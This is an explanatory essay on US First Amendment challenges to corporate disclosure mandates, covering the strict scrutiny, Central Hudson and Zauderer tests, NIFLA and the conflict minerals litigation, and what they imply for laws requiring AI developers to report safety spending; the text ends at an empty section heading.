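# Compelled commercial speech challenges to corporate disclosure mandates, and what they mean for reporting AI safety spending

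## The tests courts apply when a law makes a company speak

A disclosure mandate is a law or rule that requires a company to report or publish specified information about itself or its products. Examples include the rules that require calorie counts on menus, annual reports from public companies and warnings in drug advertisements. In the United States, a company can argue in court that a mandate is compelled speech, meaning speech that the government requires a person or company to make, and that it violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. Companies and their trade associations have made that argument against rules on minerals from war zones, share buybacks, drug prices, greenhouse gas emissions and AI training data. A law that required AI developers to report their safety spending (the money, staff or computing power that they devote to making their systems safe) would probably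 face the same argument.

Laws that require companies to report information raise a First Amendment question because the amendment protects the right not to speak as well as the right to speak. The Supreme Court established this in 1943, when it ruled that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The Congressional Research Service notes that the principle also applies to businesses, since a disclosure mandate makes a company state what it otherwise might not. Judges also class such a mandate as "content-based", because the government chooses the subject and sometimes the exact words. Outside commerce, courts normally apply the hardest test in First Amendment law to content-based laws.

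A disclosure mandate can still be upheld, but a court must first test it, and the three available tests differ so much in difficulty that the choice among them often decides the case. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), laws rarely survive the strictest test, while most disclosure laws survive the most lenient one. Lawyers on both sides therefore fight hard over whether the speech is commercial and, if it is, whether the required statement meets the conditions of the lenient Zauderer test. If the speech is not commercial, the court applies strict scrutiny. A commercial disclosure that fails the Zauderer conditions usually goes to intermediate scrutiny.

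### Strict scrutiny

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. The court presumes that the law is unconstitutional, so the government loses if its evidence is weak. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a counselor who only talks with her clients challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. Writing for eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices, Justice Neil Gorsuch repeated that it is "rare" for a regulation to survive strict scrutiny.

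Tailoring is where most laws fail. A legislature can usually name an important aim, but it can seldom show that no milder measure would have achieved it. Someone challenging a disclosure mandate can nearly always argue that the government could publish the information itself. That argument is weaker when only the company has the information, because the government would first have to make the company hand it over. Judges also begin to doubt a law's stated purpose if it exempts speakers who matter just as much to that purpose as the ones it covers.

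### Intermediate scrutiny: the Central Hudson test

Commercial speech gets less protection, and the general test for laws that regulate it comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980). In December 1973, with fuel short, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop all advertising that promoted the use of electricity. The shortage eased, the regulator kept the ban, and a utility sued. Justice Lewis Powell set out four steps:

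1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not mislead. Speech that fails here has no protection, and the state may ban it.
2. The government's interest must be substantial.
3. The regulation must directly advance that interest. "Ineffective or remote" support is not enough.
4. The regulation must be no more extensive than the interest requires.

Saving energy was a substantial interest, but the ban failed the fourth step because it also prohibited advertising for electrical services that would not have increased total energy use. Later decisions relaxed that step, so the government now needs a reasonable fit between ends and means but does not have to choose the least restrictive option. It must still provide evidence, which is the main practical difference between this test and the lenient one.

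Powell gave two reasons why the state may regulate the content of commercial speech but not of other speech. Companies know their products and markets well, so they can check whether what they say is accurate. And because they profit from speaking, an overbroad rule is less likely to deter them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some justices have questioned whether commercial speech should get less protection than other speech, and that the Court has increasingly struck down restrictions on it.

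### The Zauderer test

*Central Hudson* concerned a ban. Five years later, in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the same test should apply to a requirement to say more.

In the spring of 1982, Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Columbus, Ohio, advertised in 36 Ohio newspapers for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. The advertisement promised, "If there is no recovery, no legal fees are owed by our clients." It drew more than 200 inquiries, and he filed suits for 106 women. The advertisement did not mention that clients who lost might still owe litigation costs, which most people other than lawyers don't distinguish from legal fees. Ohio reprimanded him for that omission, for using a drawing of the device, and for offering legal advice in an advertisement.

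The Court threw out the reprimand for the drawing and the advice, which were accurate, but upheld the reprimand for the omission. Zauderer had argued that the state should have to justify a disclosure requirement exactly as it would a ban. Justice Byron White, writing on this point for six of the eight justices who took part, disagreed. He reasoned that Ohio had only required lawyers to say somewhat more, without prohibiting any of their speech. And since the Constitution protects commercial speech mainly because its information is valuable to consumers, an advertiser's interest in withholding a particular fact is "minimal".

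The Zauderer test has three conditions. The disclosure must be "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, which in Zauderer's case concerned the terms on which he offered his services. It must be reasonably related to the state's interest, which in that case was preventing the deception of consumers. And it must not be "unjustified or unduly burdensome", since a heavy enough requirement could discourage a company from speaking at all. Courts disagree about whether interests other than preventing deception count, and about whether the test applies outside advertising.

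White also rejected two of a challenger's best arguments. A court should not strike down a disclosure requirement merely because someone can imagine another way to reach the same goal, or because the law addresses only part of a problem. Ohio did not need a survey to show that readers would confuse fees with costs, because the risk was obvious.

Justice William Brennan, joined by Justice Thurgood Marshall, thought the majority had overstated the difference between forcing speech and suppressing it. He pointed out that an order to publish is as much a command as an order not to publish. He accepted a "reasonable relationship" test only on the understanding that it matched *Central Hudson*, meaning that the government needed a substantial interest and a rule that demonstrably and directly advanced it. The majority did not adopt his view, but companies that challenge disclosure mandates still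 argue for something close to it.

### What counts as commercial speech

Both of the easier tests depend on the speech being commercial, and the Supreme Court has never settled on one definition. Powell's opinion in *Central Hudson* describes commercial speech both as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience" and as "speech proposing a commercial transaction". An advertisement with a price in it satisfies both definitions. A company's report on its own operations proposes no transaction. It might meet the first definition, since investors and customers may well read it before deciding where to put their money, but a challenger can point to the word "solely" and argue that people read a report on pollution or safety for reasons that have nothing to do with economics.

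Lower courts define commercial speech in different ways. When speech mixes commercial and other elements, some courts ask whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A 2016 *Harvard Law Review* comment, *National Ass'n of Manufacturers v. SEC*, lists these factors. Other courts include information that bears on a transaction without proposing one. As Sokhansanj and Arnold recount, a federal judge in California found in March 2026 that disclosures about AI training data were probably commercial because they related to an "actual or potential" transaction, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated reports on content moderation as noncommercial.

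The disagreement stems from two explanations the Court has given for why commercial speech gets less protection. One is that the state may regulate sales and therefore the speech that accompanies them, which implies that a report far from any sale should have full protection. The other, which White gave in *Zauderer*, is that the value of commercial speech lies in what consumers learn from it. On that view, a report that helps people choose a product counts as commercial speech wherever the company publishes it.

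Speech does not stop being commercial just because its subject is of political interest. In *Central Hudson*, Justice John Paul Stevens objected that the ban covered advertising on questions politicians were debating. Powell answered for the majority that most products touch on the environment, energy or health, so an exception for public debate would cover nearly any advertisement. Utilities' direct comments on public issues kept full First Amendment protection.

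### What NIFLA did to the word "uncontroversial"

White never explained what "uncontroversial" added to "purely factual". Stenz (2019), in *The Demise of Zauderer*, found that other courts had considered only whether the information was true. On that reading, a company could avoid the lenient test by disputing the facts but not by objecting to the subject.

The U.S. Supreme Court changed this in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), or *NIFLA*. California had passed a law aimed at crisis pregnancy centers, which try to dissuade women from having abortions. Licensed clinics had to give clients a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost contraception, prenatal care and abortion, and listing a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to post a notice that they had no medical license. Nobody claimed that either notice was false.

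The Court sided with the centers, five votes to four. Justice Clarence Thomas gave two reasons why the Zauderer test did not cover the licensed clinics' notice. The notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and it mentioned abortion, "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The first reason would have been enough on its own, and it doesn't affect companies that must report facts about themselves. The second has had more influence. Under it, an accurate statement can now fall outside the lenient test because people disagree about its topic.

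The Court held that the lenient test did not apply, and it did not need to choose between intermediate and strict scrutiny because the licensed notice failed even intermediate scrutiny. California said it wanted to inform low-income women, but it had exempted most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that served them, and it could have run its own information campaign.

Thomas assumed that the Zauderer test applied to the unlicensed notice and found that the notice failed anyway. He wrote that the state must prove that a disclosure is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome, and that the harm it addresses must be more than hypothetical. California had offered no evidence that women mistook the centers for licensed clinics. The notice was also burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages. After this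 decision, the lenient test is harder to pass than White's opinion suggests.

Thomas also wrote that the Court did not question "health and safety warnings long considered permissible" or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. In *Chiles* the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that factual, noncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech still generally get a less searching review. The category survives, but its limits have become unclear. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit in 2019 upheld a city's required notice about cell phone radiation because it did not force retailers to take sides in a "heated political controversy". Later decisions struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and the weedkiller glyphosate, on the ground that scientists disagreed about the risk. A company can now look for either a scientific dispute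 of this kind or a political controversy like the one over abortion.

### One calorie count, three tests

New York City's menu rule shows why the choice of test matters. It required chain restaurants to post the calorie content of each item on menus and menu boards. *Second Circuit Upholds NYC Regulation Mandating Calorie Disclosure in Restaurants* (Carvajal, 2009) reported that the rule applied to chains with 15 or more establishments nationally, roughly ten percent of the city's restaurants. A trade association sued and lost in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

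That court used the lenient test. In a passage New York City quoted when announcing its win, the judges called the rule a "simple factual disclosure of caloric information" that was reasonably related to the goal of combating obesity. The test's conditions are easy to check here. A calorie count is a number, it describes the restaurant's own food, and it takes up little space on the menu. Exempting nine in ten restaurants does not hurt the city's case if White's view that governments may address a problem piecemeal still holds. After *NIFLA*, a challenger would press harder on that exemption, because Thomas criticized California for picking out "a curiously narrow subset of speakers". The city could answer that chains sell standard portions and can count calories more cheaply than a corner diner.

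Under *Central Hudson* the city would have more to prove. Posting calories concerns a lawful product and misleads nobody, and public health is a substantial interest. It would be harder to show, at the third step, that the rule directly advances that interest. In the ABA Journal's *The National Pulse*, Kent Yalowitz, who represented the restaurants, called the rule "untethered to any science whatsoever", and restaurant representatives said there was no proof that calorie counts lead people to lose weight. That objection hardly matters under the lenient test, but it could decide the case under *Central Hudson* unless the city described its goal more modestly, as letting diners know what they are ordering. A calorie count directly advances that goal almost by definition, though a judge might then ask whether satisfying diners' curiosity is a substantial interest. At the fourth step the city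 would have to explain why a leaflet at the counter or a page on the chain's website would not work almost as well.

The rule would probably fail strict scrutiny. Even if a court accepted that reducing obesity is a compelling interest, the city would have to show that no milder measure would work, but it could collect the figures from the chains and advertise them itself. The exemption would now count heavily against the city, because people gain weight in small restaurants too. The Second Circuit had no reason to apply strict scrutiny, and the sentence in *NIFLA* about commercial products makes it unlikely that any court would apply it to a calorie count. If the sign instead had to say that the restaurant's food contributes to an epidemic of obesity, the restaurant would be repeating a judgment about its own blame, and its lawyers would have a serious argument against the lenient test.

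### Facial challenges and preliminary injunctions

Companies often sue before a law takes effect, and the form of the suit limits what the ruling settles. In a facial challenge, the company claims that the law is invalid in general, while in an as-applied challenge it claims only that the state may not enforce the law against it in its own circumstances. A facial challenge is harder to win, because the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional uses are substantial relative to its legitimate ones, but a win protects everyone. Kaley Chiles, the Colorado counselor, brought an as-applied challenge. She agreed that the state could ban physical forms of conversion therapy and objected only to the law's effect on her conversations, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled only on that objection.

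Challengers usually also ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks the law while the suit continues. The judge considers the harm to each side and the public interest, but in speech cases the decision depends largely on who is likely to win. At this stage, the judge has to predict the outcome from limited evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court was ruling at this stage in *NIFLA* when it held that the centers were "likely to succeed", and its reasoning has bound lower courts ever since, even though no trial had taken place. A denial can also be provisional. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that the judge who refused to block California's training-data law in March 2026 warned that the company might still prevail as the case developed.

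### Why securities reporting seemed safe

Since the 1930s, federal law has required issuers, companies whose securities are subject to Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reporting rules, to publish extensive information about their finances and business. For most of that time, hardly anyone thought of this as a free speech question. For the first four decades, companies had little legal basis for a free speech challenge, since the Supreme Court did not squarely protect purely commercial speech until 1976, as the Congressional Research Service points out.

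Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court seemed to settle the question in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Assn* (1978), although the case was about a lawyer who had visited an 18-year-old in hospital after a car accident and signed her up as a client. The Court upheld the state's power to discipline him and, in doing so, listed other communications that governments regulate "without offending the First Amendment". The first was the exchange of information about securities, and the second was corporate proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before a vote.

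That sentence was a passing remark, not a holding, though lawyers relied on it for decades. No party in *Ohralik* had raised the question of securities, and the one securities case the Court cited for it concerned insider trading and a misleading press release, not periodic reports. The Court reasoned that a state may regulate commercial conduct even when it involves speech. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Court has never explicitly upheld a commercial disclosure requirement on that ground.

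Issuers probably left the assumption untested mainly because they had little reason to challenge it. Companies that want investors' money expect to show them accounts, and revenue, debts and executive pay are facts about the issuer that few people would call controversial. After 1985, a challenger could also expect courts to apply the lenient test. Issuers had more reason to sue once Congress began using the SEC's reporting forms for aims that had little to do with investors' returns.

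## Conflict minerals: the label struck from SEC Rule 13p-1

In 2010, Congress included a provision about African mines in the Dodd-Frank Act, its law on banks and markets. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were funding a war partly by running mines or extorting money from them, and the minerals ended up in phones, car parts and golf clubs. The provision, Section 1502, required the SEC to make issuers that use these minerals find out where they came from and publish what they found. The SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012), the release that adopted the rule, described the aim as humanitarian. If companies bought less from mines that paid the armed groups, the groups would have less money and might stop fighting.

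In 2008, some senators proposed a bill to ban imports of certain products containing tin or tantalum ore that human rights abusers had mined in the DRC. The ban would not have raised a compelled speech question, because it would have restricted trade without requiring anyone to say anything. Congress later chose the milder measure of requiring disclosure, which gave manufacturers a First Amendment claim.

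### What the rule required

The SEC adopted Rule 13p-1 in August 2012 by three votes to two. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold from the DRC and the nine countries that border it. The rule was challenged in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. The court's opinion in *National Association of Manufacturers v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2015), which reprints an earlier opinion in the same case, breaks the rule into three steps. A phone maker would have followed them like this.

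1. **Coverage.** The phone maker asks whether the rule applies to it. It does if the company files reports with the SEC and one of the four metals is necessary to make the phone or to make it work. Hiring another firm to build the phones does not get the company out of the rule. Nor does being small or foreign, or using only a trace of the metal, as the National Law Review's *SEC Adopts Rules Implementing Dodd-Frank Requirement Conflict Minerals Reporting* pointed out. Manufacturers often use these metals in tiny amounts, so the SEC thought an exemption for traces would defeat the purpose.
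2. **Country-of-origin inquiry.** The company makes a reasonable inquiry into where its metals came from. If it finds no reason to believe that they came from the DRC or a neighboring country, or reasonably believes that they came from scrap, it describes the inquiry briefly on a new form, Form SD, puts a link on its website and stops there.
3. **Due diligence and a report.** If the company knows or has reason to believe that the metals may have come from the region, it must investigate their source and the chain of firms that handled them. Unless that clears up the doubt, it files a conflict minerals report. The report describes the investigation, includes an independent private audit, and gives the countries of origin, the smelters and the efforts to find the mine. It also lists the products that have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'".

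The First Amendment dispute was only about that last phrase. The law defined a product as "DRC conflict free" if it contained no minerals that "directly or indirectly finance or benefit armed groups" in the region. The words "not been found to be" therefore covered both a phone maker that had traced its tantalum to a militia's mine and one that had traced its tantalum through smelters and traders until the records ran out. For the first two years (four for smaller companies), an issuer that could not determine whether its minerals had financed or benefited armed groups could write "DRC conflict undeterminable" instead and skip the audit. After that, it would have had to use the "not been found to be" wording too.

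The SEC estimated that compliance would cost $3 billion to $4 billion at first and $207 million to $609 million a year afterwards. According to a study that the D.C. Circuit cited in 2015, companies actually spent roughly $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance in the previous year. The dollar amount is less than a quarter of the SEC's lowest estimate of the initial cost. The SEC called the rule's social benefits "compelling" but could not quantify them, and it relied on Congress's judgment that they would come.

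### The 2014 panel decision

The National Association of Manufacturers, the Chamber of Commerce and the Business Roundtable sued. They mostly argued that the SEC's rulemaking was arbitrary, as the D.C. District Court's *Memorandum Opinion* shows. Their First Amendment claim was much narrower. When the appeals judges asked about its scope, the groups' lawyer said they had no free speech objection to any part of the report except the phrase.

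The district court rejected every claim in 2013. According to Crowell & Moring's *D.C. District Court Affirms the SEC's Approach to Regulating Conflict Minerals*, the judge found the disclosure proportionate because a company could post it on the web page where it already kept its SEC filings and did not have to put anything on its packaging. He also deferred to Congress because the law touched on foreign policy and national security.

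In April 2014, all three judges on an appeals panel rejected the claims about the SEC's rulemaking. They saw no point in making the SEC weigh lives saved against dollars spent, which they called "an apples-to-bricks comparison". But Judge Raymond Randolph, joined by Judge David Sentelle, held that the phrase violated the First Amendment.

At that time the D.C. Circuit applied the *Zauderer* test only to disclosures meant to prevent deception, and nobody claimed that this one was. Randolph therefore applied the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*. He thought the phrase failed even that test, so he did not decide whether the report was commercial speech. The SEC had no evidence that milder measures would work less well, and Randolph suggested two. Issuers could describe their products in their own words, or the government could publish its own list from the information they filed.

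A government list was a more doubtful idea than Randolph made it sound. Section 1502 also told the Commerce Department to list the smelters and refiners that process conflict minerals. In September 2014 the department published a list of all known facilities processing the four metals, but admitted that it could not tell which ones handled minerals that financed the fighting. Randolph's suggestion avoids this problem only if the companies' own investigations produce good answers, and many companies were also having trouble tracing their metals.

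The panel also addressed the old assumption that securities reporting is safe from free speech claims. Amnesty International, which had joined the case to defend the rule, argued that the government's broad power over the securities industry called for lenient review. The SEC did not argue this. Randolph answered that the phrase was not used to sell securities. He added that if securities laws were exempt from normal review, Congress could make issuers report the political ideologies of their directors or the labor conditions in their foreign factories. He considered both "obviously repugnant to the First Amendment". His conclusion is easy to accept for directors' politics but less obvious for factory conditions, which are facts about how a company makes its goods, and he did not explain it further.

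Judge Sri Srinivasan did not join this part of the decision. About ten days earlier, the full court had agreed to reconsider whether the Zauderer test applied only to disclosures meant to prevent deception, and he wanted to wait for that ruling.

### The full court extends the Zauderer test

The D.C. Circuit answered that question in July 2014, in *American Meat Institute v. United States Department of Agriculture*. A federal rule required meat labels to state where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered, for example "Born in Canada, Raised and Slaughtered in the United States". Meat packers and livestock producers argued that the government had to satisfy *Central Hudson* because the labels did not correct any deception. Nine of the eleven judges voted to uphold the rule.

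Judge Stephen Williams, writing for the majority, held that the *Zauderer* test can cover disclosures that serve interests other than preventing deception. He reasoned that Justice White had mentioned deception in *Zauderer* because that was Ohio's concern, but that a seller's interest in withholding facts is just as "minimal" when nobody has been misled. The court overruled its earlier decisions to the contrary, including that part of Randolph's conflict minerals opinion.

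The government still needed an adequate interest in requiring the labels. Williams rejected the meat industry's argument that they served only "idle curiosity". He noted that Congress had required country-of-origin marks on various goods since 1890, that consumers wanted them for food, and that they could help contain the market damage from a disease outbreak. He found these considerations substantial together and left open whether a weaker interest would be enough. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now on the Supreme Court, agreed with the result but warned that a general wish to inform consumers could never be enough, because it would justify any disclosure, including the political affiliation of a business's owners, which he wrote that some customers might want to know.

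Williams also relaxed the government's burden of proof. He thought the evidence *Central Hudson* normally calls for was "hardly necessary" when the goal is to tell buyers something about a product, because requiring the disclosure achieves that goal almost automatically. Judge Judith Rogers agreed with much of the opinion but objected to his suggestion that the *Zauderer* test might just be *Central Hudson* with some of the steps already satisfied. She thought *Zauderer* was a separate and easier test, and that blurring the two would cause trouble in cases that depended on evidence.

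The majority said much less about the word "uncontroversial". The meat companies did not deny that the labels were accurate. Williams accepted that a disclosure could be controversial for reasons other than a dispute over its accuracy, but the only possibility he mentioned was that it could be one-sided or incomplete. The SEC and Amnesty then asked the conflict minerals panel to reconsider its decision.

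### Advertising and the point of sale

In August 2015, the panel reached the same result by the same two-to-one vote. Randolph could no longer limit the *Zauderer* test to cases of deception, so he applied it only to advertising and point-of-sale product labels. He counted thirteen references to advertising in the four pages of *Zauderer* that White had devoted to compelled disclosure. He also cited two later Supreme Court cases that had described *Zauderer* as a case about advertising, one about a parade in Boston and one about a mushroom company that had to help pay for generic mushroom advertisements. A conflict minerals report is a yearly filing that the company also posts on its website, so the D.C. Circuit held that the lenient test did not apply. The phrase then failed *Central Hudson* for the reasons Randolph had given in 2014.

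Srinivasan, dissenting, pointed out that the lenient Zauderer test would have been available if the SEC had made a company print "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" on every box it sold. Because the SEC required the phrase only once a year on a website, the company got more protection, although almost any company would prefer the website. He said that no other court had limited the test in this way. The D.C. Circuit itself had treated corrective statements on a tobacco company's website as commercial speech. He thought White had kept mentioning advertising simply because Philip Zauderer had advertised.

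Randolph blamed the oddity on the meat decision, which he thought had stretched the test to labels that had nothing to do with deception. This doesn't quite answer Srinivasan, who noted that the same thing would happen with a disclosure that did correct a deception. A better argument for the majority is that a company filing a report required by law has not chosen to speak, whereas an advertiser has, and the state makes it add something so that readers are fully informed. This difference should matter if the lenient test rests on the advertiser's choice, but not if it rests, as Srinivasan believed, on the value of the information to the people who receive it.

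This part of the ruling reaches well beyond minerals, since very few of the reports that governments require from companies are advertisements or labels.

### The demand for proof

Randolph acknowledged that the law was unsettled, so he added other grounds in case he was wrong about advertising. Even if the meat decision governed, he wrote, the government had to show that its measure would be effective. The majority accepted the SEC's stated interest in relieving the humanitarian crisis in the DRC as sufficient. But it found it "entirely unproven" that high compliance costs would lead some companies to stop buying from the region, which would reduce the armed groups' income and ease the crisis. Congress had held no hearings on the likely effects before it passed section 1502, and the SEC had admitted during its rulemaking that it could not assess them.

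There was also some evidence that the law had backfired. News reports and an open letter from researchers described miners losing work when foreign buyers pulled out, and some of those miners joining the militias. Other observers thought the law would help. Randolph did not claim to know who was right. He reasoned that the First Amendment put the burden of proof on the government, which had offered little evidence beyond a United Nations resolution and statements by two senators and executive branch officials.

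This is hard to reconcile with the meat decision, which Randolph himself described in a footnote as not requiring proof that a disclosure will achieve its objective. One possible explanation is that the laws had different purposes. A label that tells shoppers where a cow was born achieves its purpose once they read it, while a list of products on a website could promote peace in the Congo only through several further steps. On this view, a government needs little evidence when its stated aim is to inform people, but much more when its stated aim is to change what happens in the world.

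The SEC could have relied more on the purpose of informing consumers and investors. One of section 1502's sponsors had said it would help both groups make better-informed decisions, and the SEC had received a letter on behalf of 49 investors that supported the same idea. But the agency had written that the rule's benefits were "quite different from" the investor protection its rules usually provide, and Randolph quoted that passage repeatedly.

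Srinivasan thought the majority had asked the wrong question. He defined the law's aim more narrowly, as reducing the money that armed groups made from the mineral trade. By that standard, the majority's own evidence that companies were avoiding the DRC helped the government, because Congress had expected the law to work that way. If miners lost their jobs and joined militias, that was an unintended effect for Congress to deal with. He also thought judges should defer to the political branches in foreign affairs. In his view, they should consider only whether a law was reasonable when Congress passed it, because otherwise its constitutionality could change from year to year.

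Later findings have mostly supported the skeptics, at least on whether the rule brought peace. In June 2026 the House Financial Services Committee (2026) published a letter to President Trump from its chairman, French Hill, and vice chairman, Bill Huizenga. The letter quotes the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which concluded in 2024 that the rule "has not reduced violence" in the DRC. It also quotes the economists Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim, who found in 2017 that the legislation had increased looting of civilians and shifted militia battles toward unregulated gold mines. Hill and Huizenga were asking the president to end, revise or waive the requirement, so they had no reason to include evidence on the other side.

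None of this shows what the phrase itself did. The SEC suspended it before the first reports were due in 2014, so the auditor's finding is about the inquiries and reports, which the manufacturers had never challenged as compelled speech. The 2015 opinion has the same problem, because the plaintiffs objected to a few words but the majority asked whether the whole reporting system would help the Congo. A more relevant question was whether those words added anything to the list of products and smelters beside them. The SEC's answer was that a standard phrase made the reports simpler to use. That benefit is real but modest, and it might not have satisfied Randolph either.

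### Reporting facts and confessing responsibility

"Products and minerals do not fight conflicts," Randolph wrote in 2014 and repeated in 2015, in the best-known part of the case. He considered "conflict free" a metaphor about moral responsibility. A manufacturer might condemn the war and still believe it bore no blame for what happened at the far end of its supply chain. In his view, the rule made that manufacturer tell its customers that its products were "ethically tainted" and "confess blood on its hands". The D.C. Circuit therefore concluded that "conflict free" was not purely factual and uncontroversial, so it could not qualify for the lenient test even if that test applied outside advertising.

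The SEC's defenders argued that a product either met the statutory definition or did not, so whether a company had found that it did was a question of fact. Randolph replied that a definition could not save the phrase. Otherwise, a legislature could define "environmentally sustainable" or "fair trade" as it liked and make companies announce that their goods fell short, however strongly they disagreed.

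He had more trouble explaining what "uncontroversial" means. He argued that it must add something to "purely factual", or White would not have needed both words. He found it strange that the full court had called the meat labels uncontroversial while Canada and Mexico were challenging them at the World Trade Organization, in a dispute the United States later lost. He also pointed out that a statement can be uncontroversial when a legislature requires it and become disputed later. He offered no definition of his own.

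Srinivasan took the word to mean that nobody could dispute the disclosure's accuracy. He thought the phrase met that standard because it appeared in quotation marks in a report about mineral sourcing, and a company could add the legal definition, explain that federal law required the wording, or denounce the war. Randolph had already answered in 2014 that a right to explain compelled words does not cure the compulsion. Srinivasan also observed that courts have upheld many disclosures that companies dislike, such as calorie counts and notices that a product contains mercury.

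He accepted that the government could not redefine "peace" as "war" and make companies use the word that way. Nor could it give "environmentally unsustainable" a numerical definition and make a company apply the phrase to its product, because readers would still take it as an opinion. So the judges agreed that a legislature cannot turn an opinion into a fact by defining it, but disagreed about whether "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" was an opinion.

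The Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *NIFLA* made Srinivasan's reading of "uncontroversial" harder to defend, because the Court declined to apply the lenient test to an accurate notice. The decision weakened his view of the phrase less, because the phrase described the issuers' own products, while the notice in *NIFLA* described services that the state provided.

The struck phrase added little to the rest of the report. Under the part of the rule that survived, a phone maker can write that it was unable to determine whether the tantalum in certain models financed armed groups. Canon's report for 2014 contained essentially that kind of statement, and Srinivasan presumed that the manufacturers would not have objected to it. He could not see why a shorthand for the same facts should be unconstitutional. The majority objected to the shorthand because the government had chosen words that condemned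 the company and made the company say them about itself. The same distinction would apply to AI developers. A law requiring a developer to state that its models have "not been found to be responsibly developed" would be much closer to the struck phrase than a law requiring it to report how many dollars it spends on safety research.

### What fell and what survived

The D.C. Circuit held that the statute and the rule violate the First Amendment only "to the extent" that they require issuers to state, in their reports to the SEC and on their websites, that any of their products have "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court left in place the country-of-origin inquiry, the due diligence, the audit, the report and the list of products.

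It is unclear whether the ruling struck down any part of the statute. Congress had told issuers to describe the products that "are not DRC conflict free", and the SEC chose the milder "not been found to be" because it thought this was more accurate. The court said that its ruling left the statute untouched if the required wording came only from the SEC, but it did not decide whether it did.

The SEC's response went further than the ruling. In late April 2014, about a month before the first reports were due, its staff told issuers to file on time but said they did not have to use the phrase or either of the other two labels. No judge had questioned the audit requirement, but the staff said issuers would need an audit only if they chose to describe a product as "DRC conflict free", so from then on most companies could leave it out. On May 2 the SEC suspended the part of the rule that the panel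 had found unconstitutional.

The full D.C. Circuit declined to rehear the case in November 2015, and the government did not take it to the Supreme Court. In April 2017 the district court entered a final judgment that set aside the phrase and sent the rule back to the SEC. Within days, according to Mondaq's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, SEC staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped the due diligence and the conflict minerals report. Michael Piwowar, then the SEC's acting chairman, reasoned that the main purpose of the due diligence had been to let companies make the statement that the court had struck down. In 2014 he and another commissioner had called the required wording "neither factual nor uncontroversial".

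That reasoning is open to question, because Section 1502 separately requires issuers to describe their due diligence and to name smelters and countries of origin, and readers can use that information without the label. But the staff's position has lasted, and the SEC now enforces something quite different from the written rule.

| Requirement | Effect of the court's ruling | SEC staff position since 2017 |
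|---|---|---|
| Country-of-origin inquiry, described on Form SD | Survived | Companies must still comply |
| Due diligence on source and chain of custody | Survived | No enforcement recommended |
| Conflict minerals report, including the list of products | Survived | No enforcement recommended |
| Independent audit of the report | Survived | Needed only if a company calls a product "DRC conflict free" |
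| The phrase "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'" | Unconstitutional | Companies need not use it |

Jeff Schwartz, a law professor at the University of Utah, concluded in 2016 that companies' filings had too little information about supply chains for the law to work as Congress had intended. The House Financial Services Committee letter quotes this conclusion. Schwartz blamed the statute and the SEC's rule as well as the companies.

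The rule was still in force in 2026. Companies had to file Form SD by June 1, and Mondaq reported no notable regulatory change since the 2017 statement. But the rule has little support in Washington. After the SEC adopted climate risk disclosure rules in March 2024, SEC Commissioner Mark Uyeda cited the conflict minerals rule as an example of why "social change through financial disclosure regulation does not usually work", according to Ropes & Gray's *Is U.S. Conflict Minerals Disclosure Nearing an End*.

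A bill to repeal the requirement, H.R. 7085, reached the House in January 2026. The Financial Services Committee approved it 30 to 24 on January 22, according to APA Engineering's *U.S. Introduces Bill to Repeal Conflict Minerals Disclosure Rules*. Congress Docket's *H.R. 7085* (2026), an unofficial tracker, dates the last action March 19 and does not list the bill as enacted.

The president could also act without Congress. Section 1502 lets him end the requirement by certifying that armed groups no longer benefit from the mineral trade, or revise or waive it in the interest of national security. In a House Financial Services Committee letter in June, Hill and Huizenga asked him to consider these options, citing the cost of compliance, the harm to Congolese miners and China's hold on the region's minerals. The letter does not mention the First Amendment, and by then companies had been free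 to omit the disputed phrase for twelve years.

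## Payments to governments for oil, gas and minerals: a rule vacated on other grounds

Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, two sections after the conflict minerals provision, requires oil, gas and mining companies to report what they pay to governments. Its sponsors, Senators Richard Lugar and Benjamin Cardin, were worried about the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals stay poor because officials steal or waste the revenue. Lugar admitted that the United States could not force foreign governments to treat their citizens well, but he thought the law would make it "much more difficult to hide the truth". People who knew how much their government had received could ask where the money went.

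Section 1504 resembles a law on AI safety spending more closely than the conflict minerals rule does, because it required companies to publish amounts of money rather than a judgment about their products. A First Amendment ruling on it would have helped show whether companies can be compelled to publish dollar figures. Trade groups raised that question in court, but no judge has answered it.

### What the 2012 rule required

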